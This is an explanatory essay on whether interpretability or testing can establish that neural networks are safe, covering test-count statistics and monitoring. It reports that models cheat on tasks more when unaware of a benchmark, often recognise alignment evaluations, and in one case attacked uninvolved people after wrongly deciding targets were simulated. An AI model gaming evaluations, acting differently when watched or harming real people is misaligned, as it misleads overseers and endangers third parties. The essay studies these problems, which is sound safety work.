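Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. They present this as a hypothesis. Sceptics such as Hendrycks and Hiscott, by contrast, call it a mere assumption that AI reasoning consists of processes people can grasp. ARC's unexplained network of 432 weights shows that extraction can be hard even at a tiny scale.

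In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott described the returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent". The later audit of Sonnet 4.5 is a reasonable counterexample. However, it steered activations along a direction, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, so it is better evidence for studying a network's internals than for tracing its circuits.

### A theory of training

Simon and colleagues agree that complexity is the obstacle, but argue that training follows regularities a mathematical theory could describe without decoding each network. They call this theory "learning mechanics" and expect it to support mechanistic interpretability, much as physics supports biology.

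Scaling laws, an early example, predict how a model's average error falls as developers add parameters, data and computing power, and they already help developers decide how to divide a computing budget. Simon and colleagues deliberately leave out finer detail, comparing a theory of everything in a network to a map as large as the world.

A theory of average behaviour can't by itself rule out rare failures. If a fault adds 10 to a model's loss on one token in a million, the average loss rises by only 0.00001, which would be very hard to detect with a scaling law. Simon and colleagues favour accurate predictions of average behaviour over worst-case guarantees, and they expect their theory to break down in some special cases.

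Developers can still make a model safer by controlling its training data, without decoding its weights. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers filtered material about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted later attempts to teach them the material, even after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of it. A developer who knows what was left out of a model's training data has some reason to trust the model, although one with internet access could still look up the missing information.

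### Losing the race with complexity

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that explanations may never catch up with the growth of models, but that this matters less than people fear. People can absorb a limited amount of information, so an explanation of a larger model has to leave out more.

People manage with incomplete explanations of each other. An employee who says "my bus was cancelled" has explained being late well enough, without describing their brain activity. A model can also be useful before anyone explains it correctly. For centuries, astronomers accurately predicted the planets' movements using a theory that put the Earth at the centre.

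Sarkar adds that explanations require money and computing power, and that most technology does mundane work. In studies of media recommendations and search suggestions, users rarely wanted explanations. Someone using a spell checker can correct its errors.

This argument is convincing when a person sees each output and can judge it, but weaker for an agent that works unsupervised for hours. Astronomers could also rely on the planets to keep moving as before, whereas people keep giving language models new tasks. Sarkar acknowledges that the same general model may be used in both low-risk and high-risk roles. Its record on spelling is poor evidence that it can safely manage a hospital's computers.

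### How many tests are enough?

Testing can replace some of this understanding, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose a network fails on a proportion p of the inputs it meets in real use, and testers draw n inputs at random from the same source. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

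(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If a network passes all n tests, its failure rate p is probably below 3/n. This approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

| Tests with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million |

If the testers see one failure, they need about 4.7 million tests to support the limit of one in a million. Millions of tests may be feasible when each is a short question. If each is a task that takes an agent a day, three million tests take about 8,200 years of running time, although many copies can work in parallel. Even a failure rate of one in a million would mean 1,000 failures a day for a model that handles a billion requests a day.

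The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and Barez and colleagues describe several reasons they may not. The model may have seen the test questions in training, or it may have learned a shortcut that works only on the test. If developers update the model afterwards, the results apply to an older version. Attackers also don't pick inputs at random, so a failure rate of one in a trillion offers little protection if they can work out which input causes the failure.

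### Models that suspect a test

More testing can't solve the problem if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model can consider this possibility without acting on it. But if a model always behaved well when it considered the possibility, only the other 4% of the tests would provide useful evidence, so three million tests would count as 120,000. With no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1 in 40,000 instead of 1 in 1 million, and even this assumes that those tests resemble real use.

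There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when told at the start of the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same statement barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the results, from a couple of days' work, very tentative.

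Anthropic looked for similar effects in its audit of Mythos 5.2, using interpretability tools to examine the model's internal state. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that awareness of a test seemed to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

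A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

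Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model seems to believe that nothing in the test is real. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

### Where testing is enough

Testing is usually enough when failures do little harm or are easy to catch, the test inputs resemble real ones, and the network doesn't behave differently during tests. A small network that reads postcodes on envelopes meets these conditions. Its developers can test it on real envelopes, and a mistake usually just delays a letter.

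Other uses require some knowledge of how the network works. According to Barez and colleagues, these include searching for hidden intentions and making any guarantee that must hold beyond the tested inputs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that the law requires some decisions to be explainable. He adds that AI can predict patterns in DNA and protein data without giving biologists any insight into them.

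| Use | Is testing enough? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reading postcodes | Yes | Mistakes are cheap, and realistic tests are easy to collect |
| Drafting text that a person checks | Usually | The person can catch most mistakes |
| Showing that a model can do a task | Yes | Repeated success is direct evidence |
| Showing that a model has no dangerous ability or hidden goal | No | The tests may not trigger it |
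| Making a decision that the law requires someone to explain | No | An error rate does not give the reason for a decision |
| Running critical systems without supervision | No | The acceptable failure rate may be too low to test, and the model may recognise tests |

When testing isn't enough and nobody can explain the network, people can still limit what it is able to do. Kroll points out that using a system is a choice, and a company can likewise choose to require human approval before an agent takes irreversible actions.

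Developers also use a second language model to monitor an agent's actions and written reasoning and block harmful actions. This protects people during real use and doesn't require anyone to understand the agent's weights. However, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

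A partial interpretability tool, such as a probe, can catch problems that tests and monitors miss. If a monitor and a probe each miss one problem in five, and their misses are independent, together they miss one in 25. If they miss the same problems, adding the probe makes no difference, so developers need to measure how often both miss the same problem.
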